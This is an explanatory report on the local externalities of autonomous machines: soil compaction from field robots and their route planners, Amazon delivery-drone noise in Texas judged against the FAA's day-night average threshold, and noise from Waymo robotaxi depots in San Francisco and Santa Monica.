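Another difficulty is the number of machines needed. McPhee, Antille and colleagues (2020), in *Managing soil compaction*, calculated that a grain harvester would have to weigh less than 6 tonnes to keep soil density within their chosen limit. A farm would need six to nine such harvesters to replace one large one, and one of them would have to unload every two and a half to three minutes. For potatoes and other root crops, they found no harvester light enough.

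How much ground a machine drives over depends on its width as well as its weight. If its rear wheels follow its front wheels, each run leaves two tracks, and the share of ground under wheels is

s = 2w/W

where w is the width of a tyre and W is the working width. The table applies this to a field 120 metres wide, ignoring the turns at each end. The tractor has the weight used in the Swedish simulation. The wheeled robot has the weight and tyres of the Danish-built Robotti, and the tracked robot is the AgBot described by Mier, Vélez and colleagues (2025), in *Soil2Cover*. The tractor's working width and tyre width and the Robotti's working width are assumptions for illustration.

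| | Heavy tractor | Wheeled robot | Tracked robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 10.8 t | 3.4 t | 7.8 t |
| Working width | 8 m | 3 m | 3 m |
| Width of each tyre or track | 0.65 m | 0.32 m | 0.61 m |
| Runs to cover the field | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Share of ground wheeled | 16% | 21% | 41% |
| Weight per metre of working width | 1.35 t | 1.13 t | 2.60 t |

The wheeled robot makes almost three times as many runs as the tractor but drives over only about a third more ground, because its tyres are half as wide. If every tonne counts equally, as in the German trials, average compaction across the field depends on weight per metre of working width, shown in the last row. By that measure, a robot with less than a third of the tractor's weight does only 16% less damage. The measure does not account for the depth of compaction, where the tractor is clearly worse, but it suggests that a robot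 needs to be light for its working width. The FarmDroid FD20, a solar-powered weeding robot, weighs 1.25 tonnes and works 3.5 metres at a time, or 0.36 tonnes per metre.

These shares are for a single job. If a machine did five jobs in a season and followed unrelated lines each time, the tractor would drive over about 59% of the field and the wheeled robot over about 70%.

### Trials with real robots

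The most detailed trials come from Aarhus University in Denmark, where researchers drove a Robotti repeatedly along the same wheel tracks. *Impacts of load and repeated wheeling from a lightweight autonomous field robot* (Calleja-Huerta, Lamande and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of loamy sand after one, five and ten passes, both with the robot empty (3.4 tonnes) and with a full sprayer (3.8 tonnes).

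In the top 26 cm of soil, resistance to the cone rose with the number of passes, with maximums of 1.5 megapascals after five passes and 2 after ten. Soil cores from a depth of 10 cm showed damage in two stages. Air-filled pore space fell between the second and fifth passes, and air permeability fell between the sixth and tenth as the large pores that carry most of the air became blocked. Both measures stayed just above the levels that researchers consider critical for crops.

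*Effects of load and repeated wheeling from lightweight autonomous field robots*, a conference abstract by Calleja Huerta, Lamandé and colleagues (2022), gives more detail on what seems to be the same trial. Air permeability after ten passes was a fifth of its value after one. Ruts deepened by roughly the same amount with each pass. The soil's cohesion fell after the first pass and then rose with each later one. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the first pass weakened the soil and made it more sensitive to later passes.

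The sprayer's extra weight deepened the ruts but did not significantly change either pore measurement, while repeated passes changed both. Making a few fewer passes would therefore probably help the topsoil more than making this robot a few hundred kilograms lighter.

For a companion study, *Vertical and horizontal stresses from a lightweight autonomous field robot* (2023), Calleja-Huerta and colleagues buried sensors 10 cm deep and recorded maximum vertical stresses under the robot 32% higher than those predicted by Terranimo, a computer model that estimates compaction risk for farmers. The load on a single wheel varied by up to 9.3 kilonewtons from one pass to another, which is as much as the average wheel carries when the loaded robot stands still. A robot's stationary weight is therefore a poor guide to the stress it puts on the soil.

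Lighter robots seem to affect a shallower layer of soil. For *Impact of autonomous robotic weeding on soil physical properties* (2026), Rohlmann, Peth and Grahmann took 570 soil cores at three German sites with sandy, silty and clay-rich soils, where the FarmDroid had weeded maize or sugar beet. In their preliminary results, the robot's weeding and traffic mainly affected bulk density in the top 7 cm. Its tools work about 4 cm deep, so some of that change may come from hoeing.

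Robots may also affect soil animals. *Effects of mechanical weeding with lightweight autonomous field robots* (Thielemann and Grahmann, 2026) compared plots weeded by three kinds of robot with plots that received herbicide or conventional mechanical weeding. Early results suggest less feeding by soil animals, a lower mass of earthworms and fewer ground beetles in the robot plots. Hoeing itself kills and disturbs animals, so these results don't isolate the effect of the robots' wheels.

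None of these trials compares a light robot with a heavy tractor over several seasons while also recording yields. Aarhus University's *Even self-driving field robots affect soil functions* calls for multi-season studies of robots and conventional machinery that also cover cost and sustainability.

### Water in the wheel tracks

Compaction leads to erosion when rain falls faster than the soil can absorb it. Lagnelöv and colleagues use a drainage rate of 21.3 mm a day for normally compacted clay and 5.5 mm a day for heavily compacted clay. If 20 mm of rain falls steadily over a day on waterlogged ground, the normally compacted clay can drain all of it, but 14.5 mm stays on the surface of the heavily compacted clay. On a track 32 cm wide and 100 metres long, that is about 460 litres of water.

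This water then gathers in the rut. On level ground it forms a puddle, but on a slope it runs along the track, picks up speed and carries soil away. The flow can cut a small channel that collects even more water in the next storm. A track that runs straight downhill therefore poses a greater risk of erosion than one that follows the contour.

Scientists understand this process well for farm traffic in general, but they seem not to have published any measurements of runoff or soil loss from a field robot's tracks. Calleja-Huerta and colleagues measured ruts and blocked pores, but only suggested that such tracks may become erosion hotspots. The drainage rates above are for clay under heavy tractors, so the tracks of a 3-tonne robot on sand might shed far less water.

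The difference also affects who bears the harm. The farmer bears the lost harvest, but muddy water leaving the field may silt ditches, pollute streams or cause flooding for neighbours and people downstream. That part of the damage is an externality.

### Permanent wheel lanes

Controlled traffic farming keeps every machine on the same permanent lanes. This sacrifices the soil in the lanes to protect the soil between them, where the crops grow. The Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences suggests that sauropods, the largest dinosaurs, may similarly have kept to fixed trails and used their long necks to graze on either side.

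Programmed wander does the opposite on roads by spreading wheels across the lane. As with trampled plants, the better approach depends on the shape of the damage curve. Let f(n) be the damage to one lane after n passes. If a robot makes N passes, it does f(N) damage on a single lane, or M · f(N/M) if it divides them equally among M lanes. The table compares the two totals for ten passes, using three simplified curves.

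| Damage to each lane | Ten passes on one lane | One pass on each of ten lanes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit on the first pass, none after | 1 | 10 |
| 1 unit on every pass | 10 | 10 |
| None for five passes, 1 unit on the sixth, none after | 1 | 0 |

In the Spanish tractor trials, the first pass did most of the damage, which supports concentrating passes on the same tracks. The evidence from the Danish robot trials is less clear, because pore space declined early but the worst loss of permeability came after the fifth pass.

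With a straight-line curve the totals are equal, so the better choice depends on how the land is used. On a road the worst strip matters most, which favours spreading the passes. A farmer who grows nothing in the wheel lanes loses little when they harden, and gains firmer ground to drive on. This difference in land use reconciles the advice of Calleja-Huerta and colleagues to limit the number of passes, which suits fields where crops will grow in the tracks, with McPhee's advice to put all the passes in the same unplanted lanes.

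Permanent lanes suit robots because the lanes require precise steering, the same ability that makes self-driving trucks hard on roads. But narrow machines need more lanes. In the example above, permanent lanes would take up 21% of the field for the wheeled robot and 16% for the heavy tractor, although in some row crops the wheels can run between plants. McPhee and colleagues therefore suggest that self-driving harvesters of 10 to 20 tonnes on permanent lanes may be better than swarms of small ones. The larger harvesters would still save labour, and their weight would matter less because they would always drive over the same ground. On a slope, water from the lanes would also need a safe place to drain.

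### What route planners take into account

A robot with satellite guidance can record every line it drives, so a planner could easily count its earlier passes. Soil2Cover, a research planner by Mier and colleagues, estimates how many times a planned route would cross each stretch of ground. It multiplies the length of each stretch by the increase in soil density that a model predicts after that many passes, then adds up the results. It then searches for a route with a lower total, and repeats these steps until the route stops changing.

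The researchers tested the planner on the outlines of 1,000 real fields and reported up to 30% less compaction on headlands, the strips where machines turn. But for a single crop and a single pass, it chose a different route from a distance-minimising planner in only 66 fields, where compaction fell by an average of 3.6%. Across all 1,000 fields, the average reduction would be about 0.2%. The new routes were also slightly shorter than the distance-minimising planner's, so part of the gain probably came from a more successful search.

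Soil2Cover assumes uniform soil across each field, so it can't route a robot around a wet hollow. Mier and colleagues leave live measurements of soil and weather to future work. Terranimo uses soil type and weather to help farmers choose a machine and a time to drive, but it doesn't plan the route.

There is little public evidence about commercial planners. Bulthuis (2023), in *Soil impact of headland turning operations in path-planning*, describes Fields2Cover, an open-source planner that researchers were testing with the management portal of AgXeed, which makes the AgBot. Fields2Cover then chose the shortest turn of a selected type and did not account for compaction. No manufacturer seems to have published evidence that its planner combines current soil moisture with a record of past wheeling. Even a planner that did so would have no record of the tracks of a contractor's harvester unless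 the two machines shared data.

Robots may eventually measure some of the damage themselves. Montagnon, Laconte and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Ground*, fitted a 700 kg robot with a laser scanner at the front to map the ground before the wheels reach it and another at the back to map it afterwards. Software compares the maps to measure the rut, then estimates how deep each wheel sank, how much soil it pushed aside and how steeply the loose soil can stand.

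On a freshly prepared seedbed with a watered strip across it, the estimated sinking varied with the amount of water, so the robot detected weak ground without a moisture sensor. But the signal was small. The average height change near the ruts was about 9 mm across the test drives, and the two maps differed by about 5 mm even on undisturbed soil beside the ruts. The scanners also can't detect blocked pores below the surface, and Montagnon and colleagues have not yet used the measurements to change the robot's route.

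## Amazon's delivery drones over Texas suburbs

The sound of a passing drone fades within seconds, while a wheel track can stay in the soil for years. In the accumulation model, drone noise has a recovery rate close to 100%, so no physical damage builds up between flights. But people who live under a busy route hear every flight, and may mind the fiftieth more than the first. Amazon's drone deliveries in Texas have led to a long dispute over how to measure that burden.

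### What the regulator approved

In January 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) completed an environmental assessment of Amazon's plan to fly drones from 22 warehouses across Texas. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (2026) covers up to 1,000 deliveries a day from each warehouse, seven days a week, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The drones can fly 7.5 miles (12 km) from their base, and about 7.5 million people live within that range.

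The MK30 drone is electric, weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg) and carries parcels of up to 5 pounds. It typically flies out at about 200 feet (60 metres), drops the parcel from about 13 feet and returns at about 345 feet. Its objective on each flight is one safe delivery. The FAA says the planned routes avoid obstacles, busy airspace and places where crowds may gather, such as parks and schools, but it doesn't list noise over houses among the things they avoid. The drone's cameras and sensors are for navigation and safety, and can't measure how loud it is in the gardens below.

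The FAA concluded that the plan would have no significant impact, so it did not have to prepare a fuller environmental impact statement. It compared only two options, approving the plan as submitted and refusing it. Missouri City, which has one of the 22 sites, had asked for a middle option with at most 500 flights a day, higher altitudes and no flights after 6 p.m. The FAA replied that the noise would stay below its threshold for a significant impact.

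### Complaints in College Station and Richardson

Amazon had already faced noise complaints in College Station, Texas, where it began deliveries in late 2022 with an older drone, the MK27-2. According to FLYING's *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City*, residents compared the sound to chainsaws, leaf blowers and a giant hive of bees. When Amazon asked to expand to more than 450 operations a day, the FAA received about 150 negative comments, far more than for similar projects.

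College Station's mayor, John Nichols, wrote to the FAA in July 2024 to oppose Amazon's expansion. He wrote that the city was excited to have Amazon there but could not support the whole request because residents near the base had complained about noise. In September, the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2024) cleared the expansion. Amazon agreed with homeowners to fly less and look for another base, and it left the city in August 2025.

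By then Amazon had switched to the quieter MK30, and a company spokesperson said it had received no complaints about the new model in College Station. But people in Richardson, a suburb north of Dallas, did complain about the MK30. Amazon began flying there in December 2025 with the approval of the city and the FAA, shortly before the FAA finished the statewide assessment, which covers the same warehouse. A local church complained on 16 December, and neighbourhood groups followed a month later. *Richardson residents are getting Amazon packages faster with drone deliveries* (Suarez and Corning, 2026) reports that residents have called the drones "flying lawn mowers".

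At a council meeting in March 2026, an Amazon manager, Sam Bailey, said that the site was filling about 150 orders a day. That was about 15% of the volume in the FAA's assessment. The site had filled 13,000 orders since opening, according to the Dallas Observer's *Richardson Cracks Down on Drone Delivery Following Nuisance Noise Complaints*. But the drones had to avoid the airspace over a nearby hospital, so most of the flights crossed a single neighbourhood next to it and concentrated the noise there.

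Inside Climate News' *Drone Delivery Could Cut Pollution. Can Communities Live With the Noise?* reports that one resident, Jonathan Pace, bought a device that picks up the identification signals drones must broadcast. On one January day, it detected nearly nine drones an hour passing over the neighbourhood between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. Some seemed to fly as low as 135 feet, although Amazon had told residents to expect at least 150.

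In September, the New York Times reported that 52 Amazon drones had flown over one yard in Richardson in a single day, according to DroneXL's *Amazon Already Raised Its Texas Drones. 'Drone Warriors' Want Higher*. *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones* (Rowe, 2026) covers a protest that month over noise, low flights and regulators' inaction. By November, Amazon's public list of Texas sites also included Richmond, San Antonio and Waco.

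Not everyone in Richardson objected. Before the flights began, Bill Rodgers, who lives about half a mile from the warehouse, told the FAA that the drones would be much quieter than the lawn mowers and leaf blowers already used there every day.

### Amazon's response and the case for drones

Amazon calls the drones' sound "minimal and short-lived", according to TechRadar's *'It is driving me crazy'*. In Richardson, it also raised their minimum altitude to 200 feet and then to 225, and moved routes away from Pace's neighbourhood. Pace told Inside Climate News that this helped, but the tracker still recorded occasional flights below the promised altitude. Amazon blamed downdraughts, but Pace did not believe that explanation.

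Drones are quieter to everyone below when they fly higher. Rerouting them may only move the noise, since in a built-up suburb the new route will probably pass over other people's houses.

The main environmental argument for drones is that they can replace petrol and diesel vehicles. The operations researcher Juan Zhang estimates that drone delivery could cut emissions by up to 90% and transport costs by about 40% compared with using trucks alone. The actual savings depend on which trip the drone replaces. A van may carry a hundred parcels on one round, while most drones carry one, and an electric van would reduce the drone's advantage further. Zhang thinks trucks are probably better when customers are willing to wait and combine a week's orders.

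Costa Samaras, an energy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, sees a better case for drones when they replace a separate car trip, such as a drive to the shop for one missing ingredient. The FAA expected the MK30 to replace such trips. But Samaras points out that flying faster and lower, which helps maximise the environmental benefit, can also make drones louder on the ground. A planner that minimised only energy use could therefore increase the noise.

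### How the day-night average works

The FAA's main measure of aircraft noise is the day-night average sound level, or DNL. It averages sound energy over 24 hours and adds 10 decibels (dB) to any noise between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The FAA uses the average for a whole year, which combines busy and quiet days.

Decibels are logarithmic. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, and doubling the energy adds about 3 dB. To calculate DNL, engineers start with the sound exposure level (SEL) of each flight, which compresses all the sound energy of one pass into a single second. They add up the energy of all the passes and spread it over the 86,400 seconds in a day:

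DNL = 10 · log₁₀[(1/86,400) · Σ wᵢ · 10^(SELᵢ/10)]

The weight wᵢ is 1 for a daytime flight and 10 for a night flight, because 10 dB is a factor of ten in energy. For N identical daytime flights, this simplifies to

DNL = SEL + 10 · log₁₀(N) − 49.4

An FAA filing for Baton Rouge, Louisiana, lists a sound exposure level (SEL) of 63.7 dB for the MK30 cruising at 200 feet (described in DroneXL, 2026). A thousand such passes in a day would produce a day-night average sound level (DNL) of 44.3 dB. The FAA estimated 43 dB for 1,000 passes over one spot in Texas. The Texas figure is probably lower because half of those passes are return flights at a higher altitude.

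The FAA arrived at the 1,000 passes by assuming that at most half of a site's 1,000 daily deliveries would cross any one place, once on the way out and once on the way back. This is high for a site whose routes spread out evenly. Nick Zogakis, a Richardson resident, simulated 1,000 deliveries a day to random addresses within 7.5 miles and sent the results to the FAA. He was studying privacy, so he counted how often a downward-facing camera would have a given property in view.

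Simple geometry gives a similar count. If the destinations are spread evenly over a circle of radius R, the expected number of daily passes over a strip of width w at a distance r from the base is

n(r) = 2N · (1 − r²/R²) · w/(2πr)

N is the number of deliveries. The camera would cover a strip about 480 feet wide, so a house one mile from the base would have about 28 passes a day, and a house five miles away about 3. Zogakis found at least 25 passes within a mile and warned that flight restrictions would concentrate the traffic much more in some places, as the no-fly zone at the hospital later did.

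### From 43 to 65 decibels

To combine two noise sources, engineers add their energies and convert the sum back to decibels:

L = 10 · log₁₀(10^(L₁/10) + 10^(L₂/10))

Two sources of 43 dB together produce 46 dB, and three produce about 48 dB. The FAA gives these figures for places where the delivery areas of two or three Amazon sites overlap. An appendix lists only 1,500 overflights for three overlapping areas, but the 48 dB estimate requires 3,000, so the 1,500 appears to be the number of deliveries.

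The FAA's highest noise figure for a home is 57.3 dB, near a warehouse where houses fall inside the zone that receives 55 dB from take-offs and landings. Judging by the listed distances, this is probably a site in San Antonio with homes about 200 feet away. The FAA combined that 55 dB with 53.5 dB for a person standing 16.4 feet from a frequent delivery point under three overlapping areas. The total is 57.3 dB because decibels add logarithmically.

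All these figures are below 65 dB. The FAA considers noise significant if a project raises the DNL at a home or another sensitive place by at least 1.5 dB, to 65 dB or more. Going from 43 to 65 dB takes about 158 times as much sound energy (10^(22/10)). That would require about 158,000 overflights a day, or nearly three every second from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m.

The table applies the FAA's estimate of 43 dB per 1,000 overflights to other numbers of flights over one house.

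| Overflights in a day | Average gap | DNL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52, as over one Richardson yard | 17 minutes | 30 dB |
| 300, if every Richardson order in March 2026 crossed the same house twice | 3 minutes | 38 dB |
| 1,000, the FAA's assumption for one site | 54 seconds | 43 dB |
| 3,000, the FAA's assumption for three overlapping areas | 18 seconds | 48 dB |
| 44,000, every flight from all 22 sites | 1.2 seconds | 59 dB |
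| 158,000 | 0.3 seconds | 65 dB |

Even if Amazon sent every drone in Texas over the same house, out and back, the noise would stay below the 65 dB threshold. No realistic number of overflights reaches the threshold, so it can't be used to separate a tolerable number from an intolerable one. It matters only near the launch pads, where the 65 dB zone extends about 100 feet and stays within Amazon's property.

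The complaints in College Station show that many people object to drones at noise levels the FAA treats as insignificant. Zogakis argued that the complaints proved the FAA's method wrong, but they don't show that the FAA miscalculated the noise level, which may well have been below 65 dB.

### What an energy average leaves out

DNL is useful because it combines the loudness, duration and number of flights in one figure and lets regulators compare a drone base with an airport. It also includes every flight, however quiet. The FAA says its 65 dB threshold takes account of sleep disturbance, interference with speech and annoyance.

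But very different days can have similar DNLs. The Baton Rouge filing gives an SEL of 92.1 dB for one delivery heard from 25 feet away. By the formula, a single such delivery, heard for about a minute, produces a DNL of 42.7 dB. That is almost the same as the DNL from 1,000 quieter overflights, one every 54 seconds for 15 hours.

The timing of flights within the day doesn't affect DNL either, so a flight at 7 a.m. counts the same as one at noon. Sixty flights between noon and 1 p.m. produce the same DNL as sixty flights spaced 15 minutes apart from morning to night, although the first pattern leaves 14 hours of quiet. Richardson's mayor, Amir Omar, asked Amazon to consider starting an hour later and finishing an hour earlier. If flights are evenly spread, cancelling those in these two hours would lower DNL by only 0.6 dB, and moving them to other times of day wouldn't lower it at all.

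Missouri City's proposed limit of 500 flights would have lowered DNL by 3 dB. That reduction has no value in a review based only on whether the level reaches 65 dB.

The FAA's noise measure also leaves out pitch. It adjusts sound levels for the ear's sensitivity to different frequencies, a method called A-weighting, but a whine and a hiss with the same A-weighted energy count equally. The FAA acknowledges that drones produce a lot of high-frequency sound, which people can often pick out more easily than other noise. Pace compared the drones' sound to a mosquito near the ear and found it more frustrating than louder aeroplanes.

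A correction for pitch would not change the FAA's finding. If people found the whine as annoying as an ordinary sound 10 dB louder, regulators could add 10 dB, as they do for noise at night. A thousand overflights would then count as 53 dB, still 12 dB below the threshold.

If a neighbourhood already has a DNL of 50 dB, drones with a DNL of 43 dB raise it to only 50.8 dB. But DNL is a daily average, and people hear each drone against whatever other sound there is at that moment. On a quiet afternoon, a drone may be the loudest sound in the garden.

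The estimate in FLYING that the MK30 is about 40% quieter than the older drone is also hard to interpret. A 40% drop in sound energy is only 2.2 dB, while a 40% drop in perceived loudness is about 7 dB, since people usually judge a sound to be half as loud when it drops by 10 dB. Raising a drone from 150 to 225 feet lowers its peak sound level by about 3.5 dB for someone directly below, assuming the sound spreads out evenly.

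### The case for counting flights

The simplest alternative is to count the flights louder than a chosen level, a measure acousticians call "number above". The FAA considered using it to supplement DNL but decided against it because drones are so quiet. The count omits any flight below the chosen level, so the FAA argued that it would miss the combined effect of many quiet flights.

According to DroneXL, when a flight takes several seconds to pass, its sound exposure level (SEL) is 7 to 12 dB higher than its maximum sound level. The MK30 at 200 feet would therefore reach a maximum of about 52 to 57 dB. A count of flights above 60 dB would include no MK30 flights at that height, as the FAA feared, but a count above 50 dB would include every outbound flight.

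A count gives a drone that barely exceeds the chosen level the same weight as one that is ten times louder, and it doesn't show how long each sound lasts, so it would work best alongside DNL. Using existing methods, a regulator could publish both figures for each neighbourhood, perhaps with the longest quiet period in a typical day.

The data needed to track flights over each street already exist, because Amazon plans every route and each drone broadcasts its identity and position, which is how Pace could count flights with a consumer device. A planner could keep a running total for each street and send the next drone elsewhere, much as researchers have trained air traffic software to limit noise. Spreading flights out would interrupt each household less often but affect more households. As with wheel tracks, spreading works best if people hardly notice a few drones a day. Otherwise it may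 be better to keep the flights over a motorway or an industrial area.

The City of Austin asked the FAA to publish figures for individual flights and to monitor the noise once deliveries began. The FAA answered that the law did not require either. It also said it had not calculated SEL for the Texas project, although DNL is usually calculated from SEL and the Baton Rouge filing lists it. Without monitoring, no one has to check whether flights follow the assumed altitudes and routes, though in Richardson a resident did.

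### Several fleets, reviewed one at a time

Wing, a drone company that delivers for Walmart, also flies over these suburbs and served Zogakis's neighbourhood before Amazon arrived. Zogakis asked the FAA to assess all the drones there together.

The FAA prepared the Texas assessment under Order 1050.1F, its environmental rules, which seem to call for considering effects cumulatively. Under the order, the effects to consider are those of a project "when added to the effects of other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable actions", and they can result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

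The FAA named Wing, Zipline and DroneUp as companies operating in Texas, but it did not estimate their noise or add it to Amazon's. It reasoned that drone flights are short and unlikely to interact with other activities, and that any future operator would need its own environmental review before starting. The second reason may hold for later operators, if each review includes all the fleets already flying, but it doesn't explain why the review of Amazon's flights has no noise figure for Wing, which was already operating in Texas.

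Apart from the drones, airports are the only noise source with a decibel figure. The FAA combined 53.5 dB from drones near a delivery point with 50.1 dB from airports, for a total of 55.1 dB. This is exactly 5 dB more than the airport noise alone, an increase the FAA calls "reportable" but not significant. The FAA chose 50.1 dB because it produces a 5 dB increase. Where existing aircraft noise is only 45 dB, the same drones would raise the total by about 9 dB.

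Still, adding Wing would almost certainly not have changed the finding. If Wing made as much noise as three overlapping Amazon areas, the total from overflights would be about 51 dB. A full assessment of cumulative effects would have made little difference as long as the FAA judged the result by DNL against a threshold of 65 dB. Adding Wing would matter a good deal if the FAA counted flights instead. If three companies each flew 1,000 drones a day over a street, one would pass every 18 seconds, but each company's own review would include only its own drones, one every 54 seconds.

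Reviewing projects one at a time could also let noise build up in places that are already loud. At 65 dB or more, a project's impact counts as significant only if it adds at least 1.5 dB. If each review takes the existing noise as its starting point, five successive projects could each add 1.4 dB without any of the increases counting as significant. Together they would raise the level by 7 dB, to five times the original sound energy.

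The FAA replaced its environmental Order 1050.1F with Order 1050.1G in 2025. The change did not affect the Texas assessment, even though the FAA finished it in 2026. The FAA has promised to review later operators, but those reviews will presumably follow the new order and may not use the old definition. Whether they must add fleets together depends on the new order and how the FAA interprets it.

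When several fleets operate in the same area, it can be hard to tell whose drones are making the noise. In November 2026 Theresa Gibson, who lives in Spring, north of Houston, complained of about a dozen drones a day and a sound like a large swarm of bees. The news site Chron identified the drones as Amazon's. But according to DroneXL's *Amazon Blamed for Drone Noise in Spring. Walmart's Wing Flies There* (2026), Amazon's only listed site in the Houston area was about 30 miles away, four times the range of its MK30 drones. Wing had been flying from a Walmart about 5 miles away since July. The FAA had also approved an Amazon site less than 7 miles away, but DroneXL found no evidence that it was operating.

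A resident who blames the wrong company will complain to a firm that can't change the flights. Public flight records covering every operator would solve this and make it possible to count all operators' flights together.

### What a city can control

The noise is an externality. Amazon earns the revenue and its customers get their parcels quickly, while people near the base hear drones carrying other people's orders, much as neighbours of a vehicle depot hear its traffic. They have few ways to limit the flights because the FAA, not their city, controls the airspace.

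According to the FAA, drone bases need local approval and must follow state and local zoning rules. Richardson's city manager, Don Magner, told Inside Climate News that the city could approve or reject Amazon's building plan, but that drones would fly over the community either way. A base just outside the city could still serve much of Richardson.

A city's bargaining power is strongest before it has experienced the flights. Joe Corcoran, a council member who had supported the Richardson base, said in March 2026, three months after it opened, that there was "absolutely no way" he would vote for it again. The city might have kept more of its bargaining power by issuing a permit with an expiry date, or one that allowed more flights only after a noise survey, if state and federal law allowed such conditions.

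Richardson has had to rely mostly on requests and publicity. The council asked Amazon for a new noise study, different routes and stronger privacy protections, and members warned that other cities would learn from Richardson's experience. Amazon's concessions on altitude and routes suggest that such pressure can work. In College Station, the company's need for a new lease may have helped too.

Some local governments have even less control. Amazon's base in Richmond, which serves part of the Houston area, is in unincorporated Fort Bend County, and the county has no zoning ordinances.

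## Robotaxis that honk and beep at night

A robotaxi depot, unlike a drone passing overhead, has a fixed address and a known operator, so its neighbours should find it easier to get noise reduced. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has had two disputes over depot noise in California. In San Francisco, it stopped its parked cars from honking at each other within about three weeks. In Santa Monica, residents began complaining about two charging lots in February 2025, and the case was still in court in September 2026.

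A robotaxi's local objective is to carry passengers safely and to park and recharge between trips. It can meet that objective even if its noise keeps people beside the depot awake.

### A warning with nobody to warn

In the summer of 2024, Waymo parked its cars between rides in a rented lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco, next to blocks of flats. The honking began on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Randol White, who lived next door, had expected the cars to be quieter than the baseball crowds who used to park there. White filmed more than two dozen Waymo cars in the lot, some honking at each other, and heard from neighbours that the noise peaked at about 4 a.m.

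The cars honked because of a new safety rule. In CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, Waymo explained that its cars now honked when another car reversed too close to them. The rule was for city streets, where a van driver might back toward a parking space without noticing the Waymo behind. A one-second honk makes the driver stop before denting the car.

In the lot, the reversing car was usually another Waymo, which had no distracted driver to warn and had sensors covering every direction. Cars also reverse far more often in a car park than on a street. Waymo said the rule had worked well in the city, but that the company "didn't quite anticipate" how often its cars would honk in its own lots.

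A simple calculation shows why crowding matters. Suppose each of m cars reverses once in a night, and each time has a probability q of setting off the horn of any one other car. The expected number of honks is

H = m · (m − 1) · q

Five cars give 20q honks and 25 cars give 600q, so five times as many cars produce 30 times as many honks. Real honking would probably grow more slowly, since a car can come close to only a few others at a time. Still, Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived beside the lot, noticed that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up. A trial of one car on ordinary streets would have revealed almost none of this honking.

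No car could detect that the honking was a nuisance. When another vehicle reversed toward a car, the car honked and there was no collision, so the rule had worked as intended. As Waymo described it, the rule depended on how close the other vehicle came, and not on the hour, the number of earlier honks or whether a person was there to hear the warning. Each honk also took two cars, so it would make little sense to blame either one alone. Joint penalties try to address this difficulty.

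Waymo might have detected the problem without microphones. Its software triggered every honk, so a count of honks by place and hour would have shown an unusual cluster in one car park before dawn. It is unclear whether the company kept such a count.

### Why the first patch failed

By 12 August, Waymo had found the cause and was working on a fix, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). The company's first patch stopped the honking inside the lot, but The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* describes two failures just outside it. On the first night, several cars missed the lot, drove into a cul-de-sac beside Tung's building, got stuck behind each other and honked. Waymo then stopped its cars from using the cul-de-sac.

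After a couple of quiet days, so many cars returned at once that they formed a queue in the street. One reversed toward the car behind it, which honked and backed away, coming too close to the next car. If each car reacts the same way, a single reversal at the front of a queue of k cars can set off k − 1 honks.

The first patch seems to have applied only inside the lot. On 19 August, Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, apologised to residents and announced that a second patch was in place. Nihalani acknowledged that one driverless car had no good reason to honk at another in a car park, Digital Trends reported. According to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*, Waymo's cars no longer honked when near each other. If so, the second patch depended on which vehicle was nearby rather than on location, and would also stop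 the cars honking at each other in a queue on the street.

### Neighbours as the missing sensor

Waymo learned of the honking from people who were woken by it. White contacted the company and still had no reply when the Los Angeles Times asked about the noise, though Waymo answered the newspaper. Tung pointed two cameras at the lot and began a round-the-clock livestream on 5 August. It attracted viewers from as far away as Europe, and Waymo employees eventually joined the chat, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*. Nihalani apologized on the stream.

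The video was more useful than an ordinary complaint because it showed what the cars were doing when they honked, and it was still running when the problem came back in a different form after the first patch. But few depots have a software engineer next door with cameras and a large audience. Most neighbours would need time to complain and would have to find someone at the company who will answer. A depot that draws no complaints may therefore still be noisy, because its neighbours may have given up.

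### The charging lots in Santa Monica

In November 2024, Waymo began using two lots at 1222 and 1310 Broadway to charge cars that serve greater Los Angeles. Voltera Power runs the chargers. Dozens of homes are less than 100 feet (30 metres) away.

The city apparently knew nothing about Waymo's operation there until residents complained. RetailWire reported that Anuj Gupta, the city's director of transit services, wrote in an email on 11 February 2025 that the site had never come up in regular calls with Waymo. By 19 November, the city had received more than 40 complaints from at least 15 residents, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo hits deadline for ending overnight operations in Santa Monica*. People reported being woken by 12, 24, 40 or even 85 beeps in a row.

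In ABC7's *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* (2026), Victoria Benchuk, who lives near one of the lots, says the noise woke her five-year-old son two to four nights a week. He had trouble getting back to sleep, even though each beep was over at once.

Estimates of the traffic differ. The city counted up to 58 cars charging at a site and described dozens an hour using a narrow alley beside the homes. Some residents estimated that 200 cars an hour went in and out of the lots, while The Samohi, a school newspaper, reported more than 300 a day passing through the neighbourhood. At 200 an hour, 300 cars would pass in 90 minutes, so the hourly figure is at most a short peak. Waymo's records would presumably show the actual number.

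### Noise the law requires and noise the software chooses

Waymo could not switch off the beeping. In the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo charging station is driving complaints from neighbors*, the city explained that federal rules require electric vehicles to beep when reversing, loudly enough to alert pedestrians and cyclists. But Waymo's software and the layout of the lots affect how often the cars reverse, at what hour and near whose homes.

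| Source of noise | What determines it | What Waymo changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversing beeps on public streets | Federal safety rules | No change |
| Reversing beeps inside the lots | Federal rules, with some room for adjustment | Lower volume from July 2025 |
| Number of cars moving, and their routes | Waymo's software | Fewer cars moving at once, and changes to routes |
| Hours of charging | Waymo's planning | One lot closed overnight for a month in spring 2025 |
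| Talking and vacuuming | Instructions to staff | Quieter conversation, and no vacuuming from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

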